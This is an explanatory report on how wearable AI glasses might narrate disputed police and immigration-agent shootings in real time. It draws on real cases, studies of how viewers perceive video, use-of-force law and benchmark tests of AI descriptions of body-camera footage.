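# How wearable AI assistants should describe contested violent events involving authorities in real time

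## What do wearable assistants describe, and for whom?

A wearable AI assistant is a device, usually a pair of glasses, that connects a camera, microphones and a small speaker to an AI model. The wearer can ask what is on a menu or which bus is coming and hear an answer. The device can also describe an arrest happening nearby. Live narration means spoken description of a scene as it unfolds, and it is hardest to do well when the people in the scene will later disagree about what happened.

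Many such scenes involve authorities, meaning police, immigration agents, soldiers on public-order duty and others using official powers of force or arrest. An event is contested when the people involved or watching dispute its facts, sequence or justification. There is little direct research on how an AI assistant should describe a contested event to the person wearing it. Most of the useful evidence comes from related fields, such as police video, journalism, psychology and research on tools for blind people.

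### From camera to voice

During live narration, the software passes only some of the camera's frames to an AI model. A camera can produce thirty or more frames a second, and passing them all would drain the battery and slow the answer. One frame a second is a reasonable estimate for a live session, though rates vary. Anything that starts and finishes between two sampled frames never reaches the model.

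Microphones record sound over the same period. Some systems convert speech to text first, and others pass on the audio itself. The frames, the sound and any question from the wearer then go to a vision-language model, often on a remote server. A vision-language model is an AI model trained on many images together with text, so that it can take pictures as input and write about them. It writes its description one piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. Because each piece only has to be likely, a smooth sentence can include a detail that no frame showed.

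Then a synthetic voice speaks the text, or, in some newer systems, the model generates the speech directly. Google's newest live model, Gemini 4 Live, produces its first audio in 0.39 seconds, down from 1.44 seconds for the previous model, according to *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch* (Rojas, 2026). Once the audio starts, a ten-word sentence still takes about four seconds to say at an ordinary pace.

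Google says in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) that when a wearer asks about a scene, its new glasses will redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as a design intention and advises testing it before relying on it. If the redaction works, the model will get little or no information from bystanders' expressions, which would prevent some correct guesses as well as wrong ones about who looked angry or afraid. It is unclear whether the officers making an arrest, or the person under arrest, would count as bystanders.

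The microphones may matter more. Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Google points them at the wearer's voice by default, and that they should not pick up other people's speech. This helps protect strangers' privacy but makes an arrest harder to narrate, because much of the evidence is what people shout. The speakers on these glasses leave the ears open, so a wearer could hear a warning clearly while the model received only a fragment or nothing.

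### Asked, continuous and unprompted

Products differ in what triggers the assistant to speak, and the trigger determines how much of a contested event the model has as input.

Wearable assistants usually describe a scene when the wearer asks. Meta, whose glasses are the most popular, invites wearers to say "Hey Meta, describe what I'm seeing", and offers a setting for more detailed responses. The glasses it launched in June 2026, which start at $299, have a dedicated button that starts the assistant. They run on Muse Spark, a model that Meta built for its own products and that handles images and text (Dotson, 2026, *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark*). Google's glasses go on sale on December 10, 2026, from $395. They have a 12-megapixel camera, four microphones and no display, and the wearer starts the assistant by saying "Hey Gemini" or tapping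 the frame.

In a continuous session, the wearer turns the description on once and it keeps running. Google launched such a feature, Guided Vision, on Android phones on October 1, 2026. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) says it gives blind and low-vision users spoken descriptions in real time. Users can ask follow-up questions and get instructions such as "pan right" or "step back" when the camera needs a better view. Google's glasses will also support Guided Vision, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. *Smart glasses find purpose among blind users* (Urbain, 2026) reported in January that the Dutch company Envision already sells glasses, made with the Hong Kong firm Solos, that describe the surroundings continuously once the wearer activates the feature. Meta's accessibility page lists no continuous session, but it may not cover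 everything the glasses do.

Speaking unprompted goes further because the software determines what is worth mentioning. This capability is still mostly planned. In January, Envision was still developing a detector that would alert wearers to approaching objects or people. Such an alert is very different from an account of an arrest, but it involves the same kind of decision, and a man running at the wearer might be a commuter or a suspect.

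Going by published reports, Meta's "super-sensing" glasses don't quite belong in this group, though people sometimes put them there, because the reported device captures continuously but still answers when asked. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Meta was testing a prototype that collects audio continuously and takes a photograph every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask the AI about what they saw or heard. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays that account and Meta's reply that it does not comment on internal prototypes. *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (MacRumors, 2026) adds that Meta could bring the features to existing glasses through a software update, and that under one proposal neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw footage, only information extracted from it. None of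 this is on sale, and the plans could change.

### Who is listening

Most buyers of smart glasses are sighted. Aaron Preece, the blind editor of the magazine *AccessWorld*, told Urbain that for these buyers the glasses just describe what is already in view. A sighted wearer who hears that a man has a knife can easily check by looking at the man's hand, unless a crowd blocks the view or the wearer has looked away.

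A blind wearer may have no visual account of an event except the assistant's. About 43 million people worldwide are blind and another 295 million have moderate to severe visual impairment, according to figures from the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness that Urbain cites. A blind person near an arrest still has plenty of other evidence, including voices, the direction of footsteps and perhaps a companion's arm, but may have no way to find out that the assistant got the visual part wrong. They might walk towards the danger because of the error, or repeat it in good faith to an investigator a week later. Silence from the assistant also puts blind wearers at a disadvantage, because sighted wearers can still see the street.

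The makers of these tools warn users about mistakes, mainly those involving obstacles. Envision's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, does not recommend smart glasses as a primary navigation tool, because even a small margin of error can have serious consequences. Google similarly tells users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation, safe movement or detecting obstacles, according to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026). Preece is relaxed about lower-risk uses because, if a description of one of his photographs is a little off, he still knows roughly what is in the picture. A rough description is much less useful when someone needs to know whether a person was holding a phone or a gun.

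The Californian startup Agiga developed its EchoVision glasses with input from blind users. Their 110-degree camera, which Agiga says captures 50 percent more than other smart glasses, gives a wearer who cannot see where the trouble is a little less need to turn and face it. Meta's glasses can also connect a blind wearer, sometimes with a single voice command, to Be My Eyes, a service whose sighted volunteers describe the scene through the camera.

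Police wear smart glasses too. *First a prankster, now a policeman* (The News Minute, 2026) reports that people in Delhi saw a senior police officer wearing a pair on July 20, 2026, during a period of protests; video from the march to Parliament shows the same officer slapping a woman protester. An online prankster had used Meta's glasses to film a protester without their knowledge at a trans rights demonstration in the city. In the United States, immigration agents have worn Meta's glasses while looking towards protesters, according to Newswav's *Immigration agents are using Meta’s AI glasses*. *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* (Bell, 2026) reports that their agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, barred the glasses at work in an August 2026 memo, and that the Department of Homeland Security maintains it never permitted personal body-worn cameras.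 *Florida cops are quietly using Meta smart glasses* (DeLuca, 2026) reports that two Florida sheriff's offices, in Broward and Okeechobee counties, have bought Meta's glasses.

The objections in these cases are mostly about covert recording, but the glasses also give an officer an AI assistant. The assistant could describe an event to an officer whose own conduct is in dispute and who may have to write a report about it that evening. People in view may not know the assistant is in use. According to MacRumors, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses show a light when they record, but have no visual indicator for when the AI is analysing the surroundings.

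### An invented scene, and three kinds of statement

The following scene is invented. It does not reconstruct any real case. A wearer is standing nearby with the camera facing the events.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two officers approach a man who is filming |
| 8 | They take hold of him |
| 12 | All three fall |
| 15 | Someone shouts "gun" |
| 17 | A dark object shows in a hand for half a second |
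| 19 | There are two bangs |
| 25 | Bystanders shout that he was only filming |
| 40 | An officer says that he reached for a weapon |

The scene does not establish whose hand held the object, what the object was, who shouted at 15 seconds or what made the bangs. It also leaves out why the officers approached the man.

An assistant could make three kinds of statement about it. An observation reports what the camera or microphone picked up, such as "an officer is holding his arm" just after 8 seconds. An inference is a conclusion about something the device did not directly pick up, such as an intention or an unseen cause. "He is trying to get away" is an inference. A characterisation judges or classifies an act, as in "he is resisting." All three sentences could describe the same second of video. A man whose arm moves while two people pull on it might be trying to escape or to keep his balance,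 and "resisting" adds a classification that may matter in court.

The same word can appear in an observation or an inference, depending on the sentence. "Someone shouted 'gun'" is an observation if the microphone caught the shout, while "There is a gun" is an inference from it. "Two bangs" is an observation, but "two shots" is an inference that many listeners would make without noticing. Even "officer" is an inference from a uniform, though usually an uncontroversial one. An assistant therefore cannot avoid inference entirely, and a warning at 19 seconds to take cover would depend on one.

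How the device works also limits which of these statements it could honestly make. The dark object is visible for half a second, so a continuous session that samples one frame a second has about an even chance of missing it. A device that takes a photograph every three seconds, like the reported Meta prototype, has only about a one-in-six chance of catching it. If a frame does catch the object at 17 seconds and the voice starts 0.4 seconds later, a ten-word sentence about it would end after the 21-second mark, and the two bangs would come in the middle of the sentence.

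An assistant that answers only when asked records less of the event. A wearer who hears the bangs and asks at 21 seconds what is going on will get a description of a picture taken at 21 seconds. If the camera was off until then, the model has no images of the approach, the hold, the fall or the hand. It can describe the current scene, but it can only infer what led to it.

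## What makes a violent event involving authorities contested?

People who disagree about a violent event involving authorities are often arguing about different things. Some dispute what physically happened, such as whether a car touched an officer. Others accept the physical facts but dispute their order, such as who fired first. People may also dispute what someone intended or perceived, and those who agree on all of that may still disagree about whether the act was justified. Better footage would not end these arguments. Several of the most disputed shootings by US immigration agents in 2026 were filmed by more than one camera, and people who have watched every angle still disagree.

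A wearable camera helps much more with some of these disputes than with others. It can record a movement, and the order of two movements if it catches both, but not what an officer believed. Most cases involve several of these disputes at once, though one usually matters most.

### What physically happened

On the night of May 25, 2020, the Minneapolis police published a statement titled "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". The police said that a forgery suspect had physically resisted officers, who handcuffed him, noticed that he was in medical distress and called an ambulance, and that he died in hospital. Within hours Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, posted a video of the arrest. It showed an officer, Derek Chauvin, kneeling on George Floyd's neck while Floyd said that he couldn't breathe and bystanders pleaded with the officers to stop. Prosecutors later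 said the restraint lasted nine minutes and 29 seconds, and in April 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder.

Much of what the police listed did happen, but their statement was badly misleading because it left out the kneeling. A live narrator could mislead in the same way without saying anything false. "Officers are holding a man on the ground, and an ambulance is arriving" would have been accurate but useless to a blind wearer trying to understand why people were screaming.

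In other cases the official account includes things that never happened. On January 14, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, Christian Castro, fired through the closed door of a Minneapolis home and wounded Julio Sosa Celis in the leg. Castro told the FBI that men had beaten him with a broom and a shovel, that he had struggled on the ground with Sosa Celis's roommate for three minutes, and that he had fired while lying on his back. A witness in the house said that the roommate had struggled with the agent and that Sosa Celis had helped pull him away. Federal prosecutors relied on Castro's story and charged both men with assault two days after the shooting. City surveillance video that emerged later shows an 11-second struggle and the agent standing when he fired, according to MPR News' *ICE agent indictment includes new details of shooting that wounded Venezuelan man*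 (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges in February, and in September a grand jury indicted Castro for making false statements. No court has tried that case yet. The indictment also alleges that Castro described an attacker who did not exist, which is harder to attribute to fear than remembering 11 seconds as three minutes.

Later evidence can also undercut the account that bystanders made popular. After police officer Darren Wilson shot and killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, on August 9, 2014, the county police chief said Brown had attacked Wilson in his car and struggled for his gun. Brown's friend Dorian Johnson, who was with him, told reporters that Wilson had fired at Brown as he ran, and that Brown had then stopped with his hands up. "Hands up, don't shoot" became a slogan at protests across the country. There was no known video of the shots.

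The US Justice Department published its findings in March 2015, after comparing the witnesses' accounts with three autopsies and the blood and DNA at the scene. A wound to Brown's hand came from a shot at very close range, which fits a struggle at the car. No bullet had entered his back. Bloodstains on the road showed he had turned round and come more than 20 feet back towards Wilson before he fell. The department concluded that it could not rely on the witnesses who had described a surrender, because the physical evidence, other witnesses or their own earlier statements contradicted them. It did not prosecute Wilson. Witnesses still disagreed about exactly what Brown had done with his hands.

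On the same day, the department published a second report that found Ferguson's police routinely violated residents' constitutional rights. Both findings can be true, because a police force's record may make an accusation more believable but cannot show what an officer did in a particular incident.

### Who did what first

Some disputes are over what happened in a second or less. On December 30, 2020, Minneapolis police shot and killed Dolal Idd, 23, at a petrol station while trying to arrest him on suspicion of a gun offence. That evening, the police said witnesses had reported that Idd fired first. Relatives and protesters doubted this, understandably, since the same police department had published the Floyd statement seven months earlier. The police released body-camera video the next day. It shows police cars boxing in Idd's car, and then a shot appears to come from inside it, through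 the driver's window, before the officers fire. Dakota County Attorney Kathryn Keena reviewed the case as an outside prosecutor and found the officers justified, according to Sahan Journal.

The order of events was also central to the shooting of Marimar Martinez in Chicago on October 4, 2025, but there the evidence went against the official account. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that drivers had rammed and boxed in its agents, and that an agent had fired defensively at an armed woman. Prosecutors charged Martinez, who survived five shots, with using her car to assault the agents. Her lawyer told the court that the agent had steered into her, and that her licensed handgun had stayed in her bag. Damage to the vehicles might have helped resolve the dispute, but the agent drove his to Maine, where a mechanic worked on it before the defence could examine it. In November 2025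 prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case. Body-camera video that became public in February 2026 appears to show the agent turning the wheel towards Martinez's car just before the collision.

"The car hit the agents' vehicle" and "the agents' vehicle hit the car" can describe the same impact. A model with only one picture from before the collision and one from after can't determine which description is right unless the pictures show how each vehicle was moving.

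Accounts of the killing of Alex Pretti also conflict over the order of events. Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, was filming immigration agents in Minneapolis on January 24, 2026. DHS said he approached officers with a handgun and that an agent fired defensive shots after officers tried to disarm him. In sworn statements made the same day, two witnesses said they had not seen him brandish a gun.

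Pretti had a gun in a holster at his hip and a licence to carry it. Videos that several news organisations analysed frame by frame show a phone in his right hand and nothing in his left before agents wrestle him to the ground. Someone shouts that he has a gun. An agent pulls the gun from Pretti's hip and moves away with it, and about a second later another agent opens fire. Two agents fire ten shots in five seconds.

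Suppose a narrator had said "he has a gun" during the struggle. That would have been true until about a second before the first shot, but most listeners would have imagined a gun in his hand. A longer sentence would have become false by the time a synthetic voice finished saying it.

### What people intended and perceived

The Pretti videos also don't show whether the agent who fired first knew that a colleague had taken Pretti's gun. He was standing behind Pretti, and a New York Times analysis found that he had a line of sight to that colleague, but it is unknown whether he saw the gun being taken. According to a Customs and Border Protection report to Congress, an agent yelled "He's got a gun!" several times about five seconds before the first shot. So the agent who fired may have believed that Pretti was still armed after the gun had been taken. That would explain why he fired, but it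 would not show that his belief was reasonable.

Renée Good also died in Minneapolis, on January 7, 2026, but the dispute over her death was much more about what she intended. Good had stopped her car across part of a street where immigration agents were working. One agent ordered her out and reached through her open window. Her partner shouted at her to drive. Good reversed briefly, then moved forward while steering to the right, and Jonathan Ross, an ICE agent near the front left of the car, fired three shots in less than a second.

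The next day Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said that Good had "attempted to run a law enforcement officer over", according to Reason's *2 lawsuits cast further doubt on the claim* (2026). A witness said that agents had given Good conflicting orders, one telling her to leave and another shouting at her to get out of the car. If so, the car's movement could have been obedience, an attempt to escape, or an attack. Ross's phone video, recorded shortly before, shows Good smiling and telling him, "That's fine, dude."

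The Washington Post, BBC News and the investigative group Bellingcat all concluded that the footage did not clearly establish even whether the car had touched Ross. Grainy video from further down the street appears to show the car striking him. Video from behind the car shows that its wheels were pointing away from him as he fired and that it did not run him over. Officials also noted that a driver had dragged Ross about 50 yards during an arrest the previous June. That might have made him more afraid of cars, but it is not evidence of what Good meant to do.

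Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said that "everybody can watch the videos" and see that someone had attacked Ross with a car. Good's family also cites the car's movement. Their complaints, filed on October 1, 2026, allege that Ross stepped towards the car as it was turning away and fired twice more through the open window, according to ABC News' *Family of Renee Good sues US government over fatal ICE shooting* (2026). Federal officials maintain that he acted in self-defence.

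Neither death has been resolved in a criminal court. By July 13, federal officials had handed over hard drives of evidence that they had withheld from Minnesota's investigators (Wermus, *Metro Surge shootings*, 2026). On October 1 the investigations were still "far from over" (Blume, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*, 2026). In late October Pretti's parents accused the Justice Department of violating their rights as victims' relatives (Edwards and Wild, *Alex Pretti's family say they have no answers*, 2026) and said that the government was shielding the officers (Associated Press, *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents*, 2026). The Hennepin County Attorney's Office announced no charges over either death in the news items it published between October 7 and November 16. An assistant that spoke of "the murder of Renée Good" or "the self-defence shooting" would be stating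 a conclusion that no court has reached.

Disputes about perception can also end in an officer's favour. In July 2023 a Minnesota state trooper, Ryan Londregan, shot Ricky Cobb II during a traffic stop as Cobb's car moved off. The county charged Londregan with murder. At a hearing in April 2024, his lawyers revealed that he would testify that he had seen Cobb reach for a trooper's firearm. A trainer also declared that he had never told officers not to shoot into a moving vehicle in that situation. According to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office, prosecutors consulted a use-of-force expert, decided that they could no longer prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and dismissed it. FOX 9's *Londregan charges dismissed* reported that they had also rewatched the body-camera video in slow motion. The dismissal means that the state did not expect to prove at a criminal trial that the shooting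 was unjustified, but it does not establish that Cobb reached for the gun.

### Why people who watch the same video disagree

Judges have sometimes assumed that video settles a dispute about what happened. In 2001 a Georgia deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed the car of Victor Harris, a 19-year-old who had refused to stop for speeding. The crash left Harris paralysed, and he sued. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against him, largely because of video from the police cars. The majority thought no reasonable jury could watch it and believe Harris's version, and the Court put the video online so people could judge for themselves.

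For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), the legal scholars Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans. They asked how dangerous the driving was, who was to blame and whether the deputy's action was justified. About three-quarters thought the danger justified the deputy's action. Black participants, people on low incomes, liberals and people with egalitarian values were more likely to side with Harris.

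This survey covered one video and could not show that people's values caused the difference. Participants might have differed in their experience of police chases or their views about acceptable risk. A large majority agreed with the Court, so the result is less gloomy than people sometimes make it sound. But it does undermine the claim that only an unreasonable person could disagree.

In a later experiment, *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan and colleagues tested the effect of values more directly. They showed 202 American adults the same video of a demonstration that police had broken up, and had them act as jurors in a lawsuit by the demonstrators. The researchers told half of them that the demonstrators were outside a clinic protesting against abortion, and told the other half that they were outside a recruitment centre protesting against the military's ban on openly gay personnel.

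Participants disagreed about physical facts, including whether the demonstrators had blocked or threatened anyone. Their answers depended on whether the supposed cause matched their values, which the researchers measured with questions about hierarchy, equality and individual freedom. People with similar values also gave opposite answers depending on which cause they had been told about. Because the researchers assigned the causes at random, their results are much stronger evidence than the chase survey that sympathies can change what people report seeing.

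Splitting the 202 participants evenly across two causes and four broad sets of values would put only about 25 in each group, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. Professional training may also help. In a 2016 study, Kahan and colleagues found that values predicted how ordinary adults interpreted statutes, but not how 253 sitting judges did. The study used written legal problems, so it's unclear whether judges would do as well with a video of a protest.

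Watching more closely may not make people agree. In *Justice Is Not Blind* (2014), Yael Granot, Emily Balcetis and colleagues tracked where participants looked during videos of police altercations. Among participants who looked at the officer often, those who identified weakly with the police wanted harsher punishment than those who identified strongly with them. Identification made little difference among participants who looked at the officer less.

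The protest experiment is probably the most worrying of these for an assistant. A few words about who the demonstrators were changed what people thought the demonstrators did. An assistant that starts by labeling the crowd could influence how a sighted wearer interprets everything that follows, and a blind wearer would have fewer ways to notice this influence. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment was listening to an AI, but the label was about as short as a spoken introduction.

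### Where the camera is, and how fast the video plays

A camera's position can change how viewers judge a person using force. In *Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage* (2019), Broderick Turner, Eugene Caruso and colleagues report eight experiments in which 2,119 participants watched an incident from either a body camera or a dashboard camera. Some videos were staged and others came from real police work. People who saw the body-camera version judged the officer's actions to be less intentional.

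The researchers traced part of the effect to how visible the officer was. A body camera points away from its wearer, so viewers may see only the officer's hands, or nothing of the officer. A dashboard camera shows the whole officer moving towards someone. The experiments measured differences between viewers but did not establish which group judged intent more accurately, so one kind of footage might make people too lenient, or the other might make them too harsh.

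Smart glasses, like body cameras, record little of the person wearing them, so an AI model has less evidence about the wearer than about the people in view. If an officer wears the glasses, the pictures will show the suspect's face and arms but very little of the officer. If a demonstrator wears them while being pushed by an officer, the pictures will mostly show the officer, and few will show what the demonstrator was doing. A bystander's glasses will usually show both people, unless someone's back blocks the view. People judge intent differently from these viewpoints, but whether AI models do too is an open question.

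Playback speed also affects how people judge footage. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real murder, or violent contact in American football, at normal speed or slowed down. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, slow motion made the act seem more intentional, partly because viewers felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. When the researchers simulated juries from the murder verdicts, almost four times as many slow-motion juries as normal-speed juries were unanimous for first-degree murder.

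In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, letting people watch both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it. Slow motion also shows details that people miss at normal speed, so some of the extra confidence could be justified. The researchers could not say which speed gave the more accurate judgement because they had no independent record of what the people in the videos intended. A study of 88 elite football referees by Jochim Spitz and colleagues (2018) offers a partial check. The referees punished fouls more severely after watching them in slow motion, but they were about as good at recognising a foul at either speed.

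An assistant's description can have a similar effect on the listener. If it spends three sentences on an action that took half a second, the person acting may seem to have had time to think. The assistant could quickly add "within about a second", but Caruso's results suggest this would only partly correct the impression.

### When is force lawful?

People who agree on the facts and on everyone's state of mind can still disagree about whether the violence was justified, and part of that disagreement is legal. In the United States, the main test comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction starting and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Officers handcuffed Graham and dismissed the friend's explanation. By the time they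 learned that nothing had happened at the shop, Graham had several injuries, including a broken foot. An assistant watching from the pavement might have made the same mistake as the first officer, because a man hurrying out of a shop because he needs sugar looks much like one who has robbed it.

The Supreme Court ruled that courts should ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. They should consider:

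- how serious the suspected crime was
- whether the person posed an immediate threat to the officers or others
- whether the person was actively resisting arrest or trying to flee.

Whether force was reasonable does not depend on the officer's motives, good or bad. An earlier case, *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), allows deadly force against a person who is running away only if the officer has good grounds to believe that the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to others.

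This test depends on information that a bystander's glasses often lack. They will not pick up a radio call reporting a stabbing, or show whether an officer could see a colleague remove a gun. Yet an assistant that says "he's resisting" answers one of the questions a court would have to decide.

Courts also have to choose how far back to look. In 2016 Roberto Felix, a police officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls linked to his rental car. When the car started to move, Felix jumped onto the sill of the open door and fired twice, killing Barnes. About two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, under the moment-of-threat rule, and ruled for Felix because he was plainly in danger while clinging to the moving car.

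In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events that may change how a reasonable officer would have understood the last few seconds. A driver's previous threats could make a sudden movement more alarming, while a trivial reason for the stop could make deadly force harder to justify. The justices did not decide whether helping to create the danger, for example by jumping onto the car, counts against an officer.

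International human rights law sets a stricter standard for officers. Under the United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), officers may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly allows potentially lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for certain purposes, such as defending someone from violence. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed the suspects were about to set off a bomb, but it still found a violation because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation.

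The same shooting could be lawful under the US constitutional test but violate the European Convention on Human Rights. An assistant that called it "justified" would be choosing a legal standard as well as a version of the facts.

### Starting late, or standing on one side

An assistant that starts when the wearer hears a bang applies something like the moment-of-threat rule by accident. If it had started when the officer jumped onto the car in the Barnes case, taking one frame a second, it would have captured about two pictures before the first shot, both of an officer in danger on a moving car. It would have missed the traffic stop and the unpaid tolls.

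The Pretti videos show how much the starting point matters. An assistant that began narrating 28 seconds before the first shot could have described an agent pushing a bystander. If it began five seconds before the shot, it might have opened with the shout about a gun. If it began with the shots, it would have missed the push, the shout and the moment when an agent took the gun away.

Starting a description late can make either side look worse. If an assistant had begun describing the arrest of Dolal Idd a second or two late, it might have reported officers firing into a surrounded car, with no mention of a shot from inside. Every word could have been accurate, but the listener would have misunderstood the most important fact, which was who fired first.

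Recording from only one side creates a different problem, which a longer recording won't fix. A single camera flattens depth, so a car and a person that line up in the picture can seem to touch when there is a gap between them. At the scene of Good's death, an assistant down the street might have said that the car hit the agent, while one behind the car might have said that it was turning away from him. Both wearers would have had reason to trust their assistants, because each description would have matched what that assistant's camera showed. "From here, it looks as if the car touched him" is less likely to mislead than "the car hit him", because the listener can tell that the view from somewhere else might be different.

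## How well do current models see and hear such events?

An AI model can wrongly describe an act that the camera recorded clearly. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often this happens with police video. They have tested only finished recordings, which are easier to describe than a live scene. Even with these recordings, the best systems regularly report events that the footage does not support and omit important events that it shows.

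### Two tests on police video

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested AI systems on footage from UK officers' body-worn cameras. They collected 27 recordings from 16 police forces, 118 minutes in all, and removed everything that a body-worn camera had not filmed. Each system had to list the events in a recording with their start and end times, and write down what people said. GPT-5, working only from that text, then sorted the events into 16 types, such as Taser use, foot chases, public disorder, and handcuffing or restraint. The types include assaults on officers but not assaults by officers. Six of the recordings show force that someone later challenged at a court, hearing or inquest, but this did not affect the scores.

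The researchers used five measures of accuracy:

- Event F1, from 0 to 100, combines the share of reported events that match one in the reference list (precision, P) with the share of reference events that the system found (recall, R). The formula is 2PR/(P + R).
- Time overlap is the time that the reported and reference versions of a matched event share, divided by all the time that they cover between them.
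- The unsupported-event rate is the share of reported events that the recording does not bear out.
- Speaker errors are utterances that the system missed or gave to the wrong role (officer, member of the public or other).
- Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken.

A reported event matches a reference event if it has the same type and a time overlap of at least 0.3. If a restraint lasts from second 10 to second 20 and a system reports it from second 14 to second 24, the two intervals share six of the 14 seconds they cover together. The overlap is 0.43, so the events match. This threshold is generous for live narration, since a struggle can become a shooting within four seconds.

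| System | Event F1 | Time overlap | Unsupported events | Speaker errors | Word error rate | Event F1 amid shouting or crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 63.1 | 0.44 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% | 49.7 |
| The same without its audio part | 56.5 | 0.39 | 13.9% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 0.35 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 0.41 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 38.2 |
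| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 0.38 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% | 37.8 |

The systems were much better at transcribing words than at identifying who said them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about eight errors per 100 words but got the speaker wrong for three utterances in ten. In a contested event, the speaker can matter more than the exact words. If a bystander shouts "gun" and the assistant attributes the shout to an officer, the wearer will be misled even though the word is correct.

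Only three recordings were mostly shouting or crowd noise, too few for a reliable figure. But they were hard for every system, and protests and street arrests are often loud.

Another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, classified events as supported or unsupported. It was instructed to reject an event if any important detail was wrong or unclear, including who did it and when, so an unsupported event is not always invented. To check its accuracy, two people labelled 100 events without knowing which system had reported them. Its labels matched their final labels on 96. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 unsupported events and wrongly rejected three of the 75 supported ones, so the rates in the table could be a few points too high or too low.

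The three general models had instructions not to infer intent or guilt, and to report uncertainty instead of guessing. These instructions weren't enough, since between 14.2 and 29.5 percent of the events the models reported were still unsupported. The researchers did not run the models without the instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped.

The sample is small and far from typical. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, mostly of serious incidents, and the models may have been trained on the footage or reports about it. The reference list has only 53 events. Two other AI models drafted it and two people corrected it, so it may lack events that the drafts missed. The researchers built the winning system, used these recordings when designing their prompts, and ran each system only once. Its lead of 0.6 points over Gemini on unsupported events is best treated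 as a tie. A bystander's glasses would usually be further from the voices but would show the officer as well as the suspect, so the models' error rates on that footage could be higher or lower.

*BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested longer descriptions, using 40 videos published by Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability and cut into 359 one-minute clips. Four of the nine authors work for Axon, which sells body cameras to police and has a commercial interest in AI that can describe the footage.

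In one method, a model summarizes the clip, and a second model writes questions about details worth checking. The first model rewatches the clip to answer them, and a final step merges everything into one description. Human raters found 86 percent of statements accurate in descriptions from a single viewing, and up to 91 percent with the questions. Completeness, the share of important events that a description includes, was much lower. Two AI judges put it at 25 percent for Qwen3-VL and 51 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash after one viewing, and at 64 percent for the best version with questions.

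Even the most complete descriptions left out more than a third of the important events, and they were no more accurate than descriptions from a single viewing. The most accurate version included only 55 percent of the events. Omissions can mislead as badly as inventions, as those in the police statement about George Floyd's death did. Asking for more detail can also introduce errors. In one example, the extra questions produced a longer description that put an injured man in the wrong yard. A live narrator also has no time for a second viewing.

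All the models that Gupta and colleagues tested sometimes got objects wrong. They also had trouble telling whether the speaker was the officer wearing the camera or someone else out of view. Smart glasses would have the same problem with their wearer's voice, unless the software used the microphones to recognise it.

### What one frame a second can miss

Both police tests gave the models one frame a second. Mustafa and Husain also counted any instantaneous act, such as firing a Taser, as lasting a full second. A shove or a grab can last much less than a second.

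At one frame a second, an act that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30 percent chance of falling on a frame. Suppose a man pushes an officer for 0.3 seconds and, a tenth of a second later, the officer pushes him back for 0.3 seconds. The whole exchange takes 0.7 seconds. This table shows the chance that the model gets a picture of each push, if the frames are equally likely to fall at any point:

| Frames per second | Both pushes | Only the man's push | Only the officer's push | Neither |
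|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At one frame a second, the model can never capture both pushes, and it is as likely to capture only the man's as only the officer's. Two wearers standing side by side with identical glasses could therefore hear opposite accounts of who started the fight, each consistent with the frames their own assistant received. In the remaining 40 percent of cases, the model captures neither push. One frame might show the two people standing apart and the next might show them grappling, with nothing to show how the fight began. Four frames a second would capture both pushes, though a still image of two people in contact may not show who is pushing.

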